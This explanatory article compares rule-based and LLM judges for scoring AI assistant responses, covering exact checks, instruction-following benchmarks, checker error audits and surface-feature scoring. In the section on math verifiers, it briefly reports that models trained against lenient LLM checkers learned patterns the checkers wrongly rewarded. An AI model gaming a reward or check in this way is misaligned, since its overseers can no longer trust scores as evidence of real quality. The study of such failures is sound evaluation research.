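# Rule-based judges compared and combined with LLM judges for scoring assistant responses

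## What a judge of assistant responses is, and what makes one rule-based

A judge of assistant responses is a procedure that takes a user's prompt and an AI assistant's response and returns a score. Developers use judges to compare models, to detect when a new version is worse, and to label training data for the next model. People can do this work, but they are slow and expensive, so software does much of it. There are two main kinds of software judge. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score one response or to choose the better of two. A rule-based judge is a program that scores a response with fixed code, without calling a language model at scoring time. It may count words, match patterns, parse a format or compare strings.

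LLM judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on open-ended questions about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The paper dismissed rule-based programs in one sentence, calling them "extremely challenging" to write because most of these questions have no reference answer (a response taken as good, against which others are compared). That is fair for a program that must do all the scoring alone, but it leaves open how much of the scoring a program can do and how useful that part is compared with an LLM judge.

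### Scores and choices

Written as a function, a judge is

$$f(q, r) = s,$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $r$ the response and $s$ a number, with higher meaning better. A pass-or-fail check fits the same form, with $s$ equal to 1 or 0. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, use it almost literally: their judges are short Python functions that take a query and a response and return a number.

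An LLM judge takes a context $C$, usually a prompt template, in addition to the material $x$ it evaluates. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as $\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$, where the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever the model generates after reading $x$ joined to $C$, such as a score, a yes or no, or a choice. Changing $C$ changes the judge, even if the model stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded a judging prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

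In pairwise judging, the model compares two responses and picks a winner or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of assistants, so ten assistants need 45 comparisons per prompt but only ten individual scores. However, individual scoring may miss small differences between two good answers, as Zheng and colleagues note.

Single scores turn into a choice by subtraction. Huang and colleagues first rescale each program's scores to run from 0 to 1, since one program may count to 10 and another to 500, and then take the difference $d = s_1 - s_2$. The verdict is

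$$v = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d > \tau \quad \text{(first response wins)} \\ -1 & \text{if } d < -\tau \quad \text{(second response wins)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise (abstention)} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ sets how large a gap the judge needs before it votes. With $\tau = 0$, any difference at all decides the pair.

The conversion loses little when the two responses clearly differ. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's single scores, turned into choices this way, agreed with its own pairwise verdicts on 95% to 97% of the pairs where neither method gave a tie, and on 70% when ties were included. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of deliberately similar quality. The average gap between single scores was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, and neither model scored one side significantly higher overall. Both models still picked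 winners when they compared the same responses directly. A pairwise verdict without a margin doesn't show whether one response was much better or the choice was nearly arbitrary.

### One prompt, three verdicts

Suppose a user asks, in no more than 30 words, why the sky is blue. Response A is "Air scatters blue light from the sun more strongly than red, so blue reaches the eye from every direction." Response B is "The sky is blue because it reflects the color of the oceans, which cover most of the planet and send their blue light back up into the air."

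Response A has 19 words and response B has 28. A word-limit check gives both a 1, so $d = 0$ and it abstains. A length counter that prefers longer answers picks B. But if responses in the data set run from 0 to 300 words, the rescaled scores are 0.063 and 0.093, and the counter would also abstain with $\tau = 0.05$ because the gap is only 0.03. A competent LLM judge picks A because B repeats a well-known mistake about the oceans.

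Each of the three verdicts is correct about a different aspect of the response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines a grader, its word for a judge, as logic that scores "some aspect" of performance. The word-limit check is an exact check, a program that fully decides whether a stated requirement is met. The length counter measures a surface feature, a countable property of text that may go with quality but is not quality itself. Only the LLM judge can assess whether the explanation is true.

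### Labels and agreement

Testing a judge requires verdicts to treat as correct. The label source is whatever supplied those verdicts, which may be people, another model or an exact check. Papers often report the resulting percentages side by side, although the label source can affect these percentages more than the choice of judge does. Huang and colleagues ran the same judges on five sets of response pairs with different label sources. Two of those judges, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba, scored as follows.

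| Data set | Label source | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| PandaLM | people | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| MultiPref | majority of four people | 75.6% | 74.9% |
| Preference-700K | people and language models | 73.7% | 72.1% |

Both judges agree with GPT-4's labels on nearly every pair but disagree with people's labels on about one pair in four or five. The similarity between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 can't fully explain this gap, since the Alibaba model shows it too. The data sets also differ in their prompts and in how far apart the two responses are, so part of the gap may come from the GPT-4-labelled pairs being easier. Either way, 97% agreement with a model's labels is not evidence of 97% agreement with people's.

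The percentages in the table measure agreement, the share of response pairs on which a judge picks the same winner as the labels. When ties are left out, random guessing agrees on 50% of pairs, however often the labels favor the first response. With a tie as a third possible verdict, it agrees on a third. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs without ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. The GPT-4 results are dated, but the human ones are still useful for judging how much room a score leaves for improvement. On questions like these, a judge that scores 80% without ties agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does.

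Preference labels also serve as training data. A reward model is a model trained on such labels to give a response a numerical score. In the usual recipe, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe it, human annotators rank responses, the developers fit a reward model to the rankings, and they then train the assistant to score well on it. The fitting commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula,

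$$P(r_1 \text{ beats } r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}},$$

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. A reward model has the form $f(q, r) = s$, like a rule-based judge, but millions or billions of learned weights produce the number. Nobody prompts it for a verdict either, so it belongs to neither of the two main kinds.

### Why look beyond the LLM judge

LLM judges can be expensive and slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that labeling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 costs about $300 to $360, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of pairs. In their tests, GPT-5 with reasoning took ten seconds to judge each pair, so 20,000 pairs would take more than two days. LLM judges are also opaque. They can write justifications, but nobody can easily verify that a justification produced the verdict, and the judge may have favored a response for its length or position.

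The last complaint, which people tend to notice late, is that an LLM judge must read every response again when a team revises a single criterion. If the user in the example lowers the limit from 30 words to 20, the owner of the word-limit check edits one number, reruns the check over the whole data set with almost no compute, and finds that A now wins.

### Where "rule-based" ends

Researchers use "rule-based" loosely, and some judges they call rule-based are LLM judges. To tell the two apart, one can check what runs at scoring time, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a reader can trace the verdict back to the text.

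A regular expression, a pattern for searching text, passes all of these tests. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, relies on checks of this sort. One returns true if the response, split at the spaces, has at most 800 pieces; another searches for the phrases "cloud storage" and "open-source". A language model wrote these checks, but they are still rule-based because the model plays no part once the code exists, and anyone can read the code. The same is true of the longer judging programs of Huang and colleagues, which are scoring functions that a language model writes once and a computer then runs on many responses.

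A readability formula is also a rule-based judge. The Flesch score is a weighted sum of words per sentence and syllables per word. Its weights came from data but have stayed fixed since, and a reader could compute the score by hand.

It is harder to say whether code that calls a small trained classifier is rule-based. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models obey formatting instructions while they reason. It used string matching and regular expressions to check five of its six types of instruction. For the sixth, reasoning in a given language, it used a trained language-identification tool, because rules for telling languages apart are hard to write. Such tools can fail the repeatability test. The langdetect library, for example, is a small statistical classifier (a naive Bayesian filter, according to Debian's *python3-langdetect* page). Its page on PyPI, the Python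 package index, warns that a short or ambiguous text may get a different answer on each run unless the programmer fixes the random seed.

A check built on such a tool still counts as rule-based. No language model runs, a fixed seed makes the results repeatable, and the learned part answers only one narrow question, whether the response is in the language the user asked for. A visible rule then acts on that answer. A classifier trained to output "good" or "bad" would not count, however small, because the learned part would give the verdict itself, which makes the program a small reward model.

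Embedding models don't count as rule-based judges. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists, and a program can then score a response by its closeness to the prompt or to a reference answer. This method needs no judging prompt and gives nearly the same output each time, but the embedding model is usually a language model whose internal state is used as the output, and a reader can't tell why a response scored 0.83 rather than 0.79. One of the programs that Huang and colleagues show also computes a closeness score, but it is rule-based because it uses only word counts, so every term in the sum corresponds to a word in the text. They draw a similar line in their instructions to the model that writes the programs, allowing common Python libraries but not heavy machine-learning ones.

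A written rubric in an LLM judge's prompt is the case most likely to be mistaken for a rule-based judge. The rules may be strict and numbered, but they are in natural language, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that their ambiguity affects the result. In a method called Rule Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI split a safety policy into statements such as "Response contains a short apology". A language model acted as the judge by estimating the probability that each statement was true, and code then added up the probabilities with fitted weights. Unlike the output of fixed code, the estimates varied with the grader model used. Their accuracy against labels the researchers made by hand was 44% with the smallest model and 94% with the largest.

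Repeatability is a weak test of whether a judge is rule-based. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four LLM judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. Verdicts still flipped, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and benchmark. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, these flips largely averaged out of the overall ranking, so they matter more to someone relying on a single verdict. A judge with a 0.13% flip rate is repeatable enough for most purposes, while the language detector langdetect may not be if it runs without a seed. The definition of a rule-based judge therefore has to depend on what runs at scoring time, and the other two tests mostly explain why the distinction matters.

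Both rule-based judges and LLM judges can make mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a rule-based math checker that rejected the correct answer *f*(*x*) = 2*x* because the response had put it in a formatting box. The language model o3 accepted that answer, but it also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right.

### Three jobs for a rule-based judge

A rule-based judge can replace the LLM judge and score every response by itself. This is the most demanding use, because nothing else catches what the code misses. It suits requirements that code can fully check, and perhaps large labeling jobs where some errors are acceptable.

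A rule-based judge can also be a baseline that the LLM judge must beat. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and a rule that only counts words agrees on 68% of the same pairs. The LLM judge is 25 points above chance but only seven points above the word count. The baseline doesn't have to be a good judge, and a crude one helps because everyone knows what information it leaves out.

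A rule-based judge can also be one member of a committee, a set of judges whose verdicts are merged into one. In a committee, the program can be narrow and abstain often, as long as it is right more often than chance when it votes and its mistakes differ from the other members'. Anthropic describes two simple ways to combine graders. The first adds up weighted scores and requires the total to reach a threshold, and the second requires every grader to pass. For the sky question with a 20-word limit, the second method would reject B both for its length and for what it says about the oceans.

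## Exact checks: requirements that code can decide

Some requirements take little judgment to check. If a user asks for no more than 30 words, a program can count them, and a language model can at best get the same number. Exact checks rarely miscount. Most of their errors come from translating a phrase such as "three sentences" into steps a computer can follow.

| Requirement | What the code does | What someone has to define first |
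|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 words | Splits the text and counts | Whether "state-of-the-art" is one word or four |
| A required or banned word | Searches the text | Whether capitals, plurals and parts of longer words count |
| Valid JSON | Runs a parser | Whether other text may surround the JSON |
| A given language | Runs a language detector | How many foreign words are acceptable |
| The right final answer | Compares it with a reference answer | Which forms of the answer are equal |
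| Agreement with a record | Looks up the entry | Which record to use, and for what date |

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, built a benchmark from 36 types of requirements, all of which code can decide. Vasileva rejected "Maintain formal tone throughout" because judging it takes a sense of style, and a demand for factual accuracy because checking it takes knowledge of the world. Vasileva also dropped an anagram requirement because the program would need a way to tell which rearrangements of letters are English words, although a dictionary lookup could arguably have settled that.

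### One check, line by line

Here is a short Python check for the number of sentences. Its splitting pattern is the one that caused trouble in Vasileva's benchmark.

```python
def has_n_sentences(text, n):
    text = text.strip()
    pieces = re.split(r"(?<=[.!?])\s+", text)
    return len(pieces) == n
```

The second line removes blank space from both ends of the text. The third cuts the text wherever white space directly follows a period, exclamation mark or question mark. The last line returns true if the number of pieces equals *n*. The function correctly finds two pieces in "It rained. We left." but miscounts some other texts. Deleting asterisks and anything that looks like a list number improves the results for some texts but makes them worse for others.

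| Text | Reader's count | Code's count | Count after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1. Unplug it. 2. Wait. 3. Plug it in.` | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| `**Unplug it.** Then wait.` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `Dr. Lee moved to the U.S. in 1990.` | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| `She left in 1990. He stayed.` | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the code counts an extra sentence for the period after each list number. In the second, it misses a sentence break because the asterisks that mark bold text in markdown formatting come between the period and the space. If the user asked for three sentences, the original check fails the list and passes the single sentence about Dr. Lee. The repair fixes the first two rows, but in the last row it deletes the year and joins two sentences.

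A trained sentence splitter would handle abbreviations better, but the check would then depend on a small statistical tool, as language checks already do. For word counts, Vasileva took a simpler approach and put the code's definition in the prompt, telling the model that a word is any "whitespace-separated token". The code then checks exactly what the prompt asked for. Ordinary users don't define these terms in their prompts, so a developer who checks real conversations has to guess what they meant by a word or a sentence.

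### IFEval and its successors

Checks of this kind became standard with IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of requirement, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Python code checks whether a response meets each requirement.

IFEval reports a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring runs each check on the response as written. Loose scoring also runs it on versions with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. This gives $2^3 = 8$ versions, including the original, and the response passes if any version does. Loose scoring lets a response pass despite a chatty opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a response that breaks the requirement. For example, if the limit is 50 words and a response has 60, with 12 of them in the last line, it fails the strict check but passes the loose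 one, because removing the last line leaves 48 words.

IFEval is now mainly of historical interest. Its prompts contain only 1.5 requirements on average, and a 2025 successor, IFBench, showed that models had overfitted to its 25 types of requirement. Later benchmarks use new types and put more requirements in each prompt. Vasileva (August 2026) used up to 12 per prompt and ran 369,753 checks on 15 models. With eight requirements per prompt, the models met 40.7% of the individual requirements but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies exact checks to models that use software tools. Its code checks every step, for example whether the model called a particular tool more often than the instructions allow. None of the nine models tested completed more than 20% of the tasks when every requirement had to be met.

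All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the checker's own errors. If each check wrongly fails a good response with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, a response that meets all $k$ requirements still fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - e)^k.$$

If a checker wrongly fails 1% of the requirements a response meets, and these errors are independent, it will reject 11.4% of responses that meet all 12 of their requirements, or about one in nine.

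### Which requirements go to code

Real instructions mix requirements that code can decide with others that it can't. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects 707 instructions for 50 AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. GPT-4o proposed how to check each of the 8,415 requirements and wrote any code needed, and people then reviewed its choices.

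Code alone can check keywords and simple format patterns, while an LLM judge checks requirements that depend on meaning, such as a style suitable for children. For a requirement that applies to only part of a response, such as "The abstract should be no less than 100 words", a language model first finds the abstract and code then counts its words. This mixed method is not an exact check, because it uses a language model at scoring time. The code counts reliably, but if the model includes the title and the author's address in the abstract, the total will include those words too.

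For conditional requirements, evaluators must also decide how to score a response when the condition isn't met. One of Qi and colleagues' examples asks for the keyword "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words. A 60-word response can't break that rule, but whether it deserves credit for following the rule is debatable. Qi and colleagues leave such cases out of the score. Suppose an instruction has ten requirements, four of which don't apply, and the response meets three of the other six. Leaving the four out gives a score of 50%, while counting them as met gives 70%.

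Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, make the sorting automatic and treat conditions with formal logic. Their system, NSVIF, starts by having a language model list the requirements in a prompt and write a formula that connects them. If $L$ stands for "the response exceeds 100 words" and $K$ for "it contains the keyword", the formula for the example is

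$$L \rightarrow K,$$

which is false only when the response is long and lacks the keyword. The model then labels each requirement as logical or semantic. For logical ones it writes Python code, and for semantic ones it writes a short prompt for an LLM judge. Finally Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict. If the Python code crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it before an LLM judge takes over that requirement.

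Su and colleagues tested this on 820 labeled examples and found that it clearly outperformed LLM judges that assess the whole instruction directly. They built their own test set because an older one recorded only which of two responses people preferred, and a preferred response may still break a requirement. The first step is the weak point because if the model overlooks a requirement, the solver can't detect the omission and the requirement goes unchecked. Because a model writes new code for each prompt, the system as a whole is closer to a careful LLM judge than to a rule-based one.

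### How well LLM judges verify requirements

Writing code to check each requirement is worth the trouble only if it beats asking an LLM judge. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well such judges do, using 842 instructions, each split into a checklist, and 6,011 responses. Existing scripts or human annotators determined which checklist items each response met, and the judges were tested on whether they reached the same verdicts.

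The results use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of a judge's findings that are right, with recall $R$, the share of real cases it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for met and violated requirements. They also used the checklist results to rank the responses and compared this ranking with the correct ranking using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

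| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |

The first column makes every judge look better than it is. Responses met 74.6% of the requirements, so a one-line program that always answers "met" has a precision of 0.746, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.85 over the whole data set. Wen and colleagues average their scores over examples, so the comparison is rough, but Qwen-3-32B's 0.853 is hardly evidence of skill. The column for violations is more useful because the one-line program scores 0 there. The best of these 2025 models was already fairly close to the human annotators, and newer models may do better.

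The judges did best on numbers and format and worst on style and on requirements about the social situation. That somewhat weakens the case for checklist methods that write code only for exactly checkable items, because the code replaces LLM judges where they already do best. The checklist itself clearly helps, since GLM-4.6's ranking correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.270 when it compared whole responses without one. The judges also did worse on instructions with more requirements, which supports Vasileva's reason for not using LLM judges in a benchmark with up to 12 requirements per instruction.

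In a small direct comparison by Vasileva, an LLM judge agreed with code on all 300 sampled checks. A sample of that size can't rule out a true disagreement rate of about 1%. Still, a strong model given one requirement at a time can probably verify most counts. When it can, cost and repeatability are better reasons to use code than accuracy.

### Checkers that a language model writes

People used to write exact checks by hand, which is slow when every prompt has different requirements. Language models now write many of them, but their first drafts vary in quality. For the CCTU benchmark, Ye and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B write the checking code for 200 test cases. Graduate students reviewed the code until two reviewers in a row found nothing wrong, and they corrected it in 54 cases (27%).

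Many of the draft checkers were too strict. Where the instructions asked for markdown formatting, one checker required a heading, a list and emphasized text, but the corrected version accepts any one of the three. Another checker was supposed to test only for valid JSON but also required between 10 and 30 words. A separate check already covered length, so a response of the wrong length would have lost credit twice. The reviewers also found faults in the instructions. One prompt required the whole answer to be a JSON object and to end with a period, which is impossible, so an accurate checker would have failed every response.

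*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, April 2026) replaces much of the human correction with a search. It starts from prompts and responses labeled, for example, by whether each response solved its task. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, and each function returns 1 if the response has some property and 0 if not. The program then repeatedly picks a promising set and gives its code and a sample of its mistakes to a model acting as critic. Using the critique, the model writes up to three revised sets. The search runs for 20 rounds.

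To choose which set to revise next, the program calculates

$$\text{value} = F_1 + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta m + \gamma g,$$

where $T$ is the number of choices made so far, $t$ is how often the program has already chosen this set, and $m$ is the number of functions in it. The term $g$ is 1 if the set correctly identifies more than half of the good responses and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. The square root gives neglected sets a chance. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $T = 10$, and two sets equal in size and in $g$. A set with an F1 score of 0.60 that the program has chosen three times gets 0.60 + 0.077 = 0.677. One with 0.55 that it has never chosen gets 0.55 + 0.155 = 0.705, so the program revises the weaker set next.

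With GPT-5.4 as the writer, F1 on ComplexFuncBench, a test of calling software functions correctly, rose from 30.1 to 85.1 on a scale of 100. With Gemini-3.1 Pro, F1 on IFBench rose from 29.4 to 81.5. The final sets had one to six functions. The F1 scores are probably too high, because they come from the same labeled data that guided the search and because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best run.

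A better test is to apply the finished functions to another model's answers to the same questions. On ComplexFuncBench, the F1 of Gemini-3.1 Pro's functions fell from 96.4 to 74.3. The F1 of GPT-5.4's functions fell from 85.1 to 49.7, the same score as its first draft, and GPT-5.4 mini's revised functions did slightly worse than its draft. On IFBench, the gains mostly held. The method can therefore find checks that work on new responses, but a developer needs fresh labels to know whether it has. When the label is something like a correct solution to a math problem, these functions are also not exact checks in the full sense, because they test for signs of correctness that a wrong answer can also have.

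### How exact checks err

Vasileva gives the most detailed account of errors in exact checks, based on an audit of an early version of the benchmark with 30 checks. Of the 55,962 failures the code reported, 5,733 (10.2%) were doubtful or wrong. These fall into eight classes, whose counts add up to slightly more than 5,733.

| Source of the error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A comment about the requirement breaks it | 3,721 | A closing note that the text avoids the letter "j" |
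| Markdown symbols count as text | 892 | "# History" begins with "#" and not "H" |
| Code blocks count as prose | 503 | Periods inside code add sentences |
| List numbers split sentences | 379 | "1." becomes a sentence |
| A puzzle has several solutions | 234 | The checker accepts only the stored one |
| Words replace digits in a numbered list | 126 | "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit" |
| The format differs slightly | 124 | Asterisks instead of dashes as bullets |
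| The wording of a relation differs | 92 | "is above" instead of "above" |

In the largest class, the code penalizes models that otherwise did the task well. GPT-5.4 Pro would write a whole essay without the banned letter and then mention the letter in a note saying it had succeeded. Such notes accounted for 78% of its failures on this requirement. Vasileva counts these cases as errors of the code, but the instruction bans the letter "anywhere" in the response, with "no exceptions", so the note does break the rule as worded. The asterisk bullets are arguably real failures too, because the instruction explicitly asked for dashes.

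Vasileva also wrote the checks a second time and ran both versions on 25,000 cases. Excluding the errors already found, the two versions agreed 99.98% of the time. This is good evidence that the code implements its definitions correctly, but little evidence that the definitions are right, because a second program that also splits sentences at every period will repeat the same mistake.

The fix for the two largest classes was to have models put their final answer between tags and to score only the text inside. Some errors then came from the step that finds the tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses, and when they were missing, the code scored the whole response, including the model's reasoning. When a response quoted the instruction about tags before giving its answer, the code extracted the quotation as the answer, which affected at least 7,581 results.

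An LLM judge helped to find that error, although the benchmark doesn't use one for scoring. For the final version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 reexamined samples of responses that had narrowly failed, and Vasileva checked each disagreement by hand. The review also found a bug in the code that reads answers to logic puzzles, which had caused 1,051 incorrect failures. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed these problems before the final analysis but left one known gap in the code that reads ordered lists, where about 27% of the sampled failures were incorrect.

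Wrong passes are harder to notice because few people review successes. One way to look for them is to set impossible tasks, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". Vasileva's benchmark has 444 such prompts, and no response passed any of them. But the checks did pass responses that met the wording of a requirement but not its purpose. When a prompt asked for a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of the passing responses contained empty ones.

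### Matching a final answer

When a task has one right answer, a program can compare the response with a reference answer. Plain string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, so math checkers first convert both answers to a standard form and may use algebra software to test whether they are equal. It is hard to predict every acceptable answer. Of Vasileva's 189 logic puzzles, 106 had more than one valid solution, but the checker stored only one. This was easy to fix because a program can try all 36 possible arrangements and accept any that fits the clues.

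There is no such short list for mathematics in general. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), a study of checkers for math answers, found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an equivalent but unexpected form. This problem got worse as the answering models became stronger. Checkers built on language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but when they provided the reward during training, the model being trained learned to produce patterns that they wrongly accepted.

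Wrongly rejecting a good answer in training wastes that answer. Wrongly accepting a bad one can do more harm, because the model can then repeat whatever earned the reward. For training, a strict rule that misses some correct answers can therefore be safer than a lenient judge. In a one-time evaluation, the model can't adapt to the checker, so the model-based checker may well be the better choice.

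### Looking up a fact in a record

A lookup checks a claim against a stored record and needs no language model. Shah, Kakade and Patel (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, November 2026) compared lookups with LLM judges on one narrow task, spotting answers that cite a technical standard after a newer one has replaced it. They used 48 replacements listed in the official index of internet standards. For each, they wrote an answer that cited the old document after its replacement, and correct answers to test for false alarms. One correct answer cited the same old document for a date when it was still valid, and another cited a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

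With a complete record, the lookup caught all 48 outdated citations and raised no false alarms. The LLM judges, given the same record, caught nearly all of them, so they added nothing to the lookup. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 citations each judge caught when it saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, with and without the incomplete record.

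| Judge | Documents only | Documents and damaged record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |
| Lookup alone | not applicable | 0 |

The lookup can't catch a replacement that its record lacks. More surprisingly, the LLM judges often followed the record even though they had been given evidence against it. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. With a warning that the record was incomplete, or a label calling it an unverified note, every judge except Gemma caught most of the replacements the record had made it miss. False alarms also returned, because judges working from the documents sometimes mistook an update for a replacement when the two titles were nearly identical.

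For this task, it would have been better to run the two methods separately. The lookup on the damaged record still catches the 24 outdated citations whose replacements the record lists, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from the documents alone, caught 23 of the other 24. Flagging an answer when either method found a problem would have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but it would also have included Gemini's false alarms.

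## Scores from surface features and from overlap with a reference answer

A program can't check exactly whether an explanation is clear or an essay is well argued, but it can score these qualities indirectly by counting surface features or comparing the response's wording with a reference answer's. The value of such a score depends on how strongly it correlates with quality and whether it still does once people rely on it.

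### Project Essay Grade

Scoring text by its surface features is much older than language models. Ellis Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) describes Project Essay Grade, which began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page coined the word "trin" for a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can measure that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

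At least four teachers graded each of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each. Multiple regression then found the weights $b_0, \dots, b_{30}$ that brought the sum

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_{30} x_{30}$$

as close as possible to the teachers' grades, where $x_1$ to $x_{30}$ are an essay's proxes. The best single predictors were the variation in word length, with a correlation of 0.53, and the average word length, with 0.51. Commas (0.34) and the length of the essay (0.32) also helped, while the number of paragraphs (0.06) hardly did.

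The weighted sum correlated with the grades at 0.71, so it accounted for about half of their variation. Page's first report, in 1966, gave a correlation of 0.65 for 276 essays and 32 features (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*). In a harder test, Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others, which four teachers also graded. Page printed the correlations between each pair of the five judges (the teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", without identifying the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

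*Look Upon Ayodha* (Davis, 1965), a memorandum for the testing company ETS, was an early criticism of three of the project's first papers. Others told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but could never handle originality. In response, Page had English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers per essay. The same 30 proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) slightly better than those for mechanics (0.69), so the essays that teachers found creative tended to share countable features. This doesn't show that the program could recognize an original essay without those features, and Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order.

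The more lasting objection is that a prox can fail to reflect its trin. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares proxes to a wall of books, which suggests a well-read owner although anybody can buy books by the foot. ETS's later program e-rater judged an essay's organization and development by the number and average length of its paragraphs, so nonsense essays could score well. Good writing could also score badly. Perelman cites a report that several early programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only twos and threes. Page accepted that proxes differ from trins but thought they were good enough approximations, telling Education Week (1995) that "the 'proxes' do a good job".

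### What goes with people's ratings and votes

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did something similar for AI assistants. They used PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered the same prompt, and each person rated the answers from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of each response and estimated how the rating changed with each feature, holding the others constant. They compared only responses to the same prompt, and adjusted for the model and the response's position on the screen.

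| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |

A standard deviation here is the typical spread of a feature among responses to one prompt. Length is on a log scale, so going from 50 to 100 words counts as much as going from 200 to 400. Relevance isn't a surface feature because an embedding model computes it. Length has the largest figure, 5.56 points, but this is small compared with the usual gap of 52 points between a person's highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt.

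Chen and colleagues also tested what Page would call proxes against trins. For each of seven qualities in a survey, such as factuality or safety, they designed a stand-in that a program could compute and compared it with participants' ratings of their chosen response on that quality. Only two of the seven stand-ins clearly tracked their intended quality. The density of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to perceived factuality (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match), and length alone did better (0.09). Fitting weights to human grades, as Page did, is safer than guessing which count stands for which quality.

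Another difficulty, seen with formatting, is that surface features occur together. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see two anonymous responses and pick the better one. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with terms for each language model's general popularity and for each difference in style. The table gives the change in a response's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other response.

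| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

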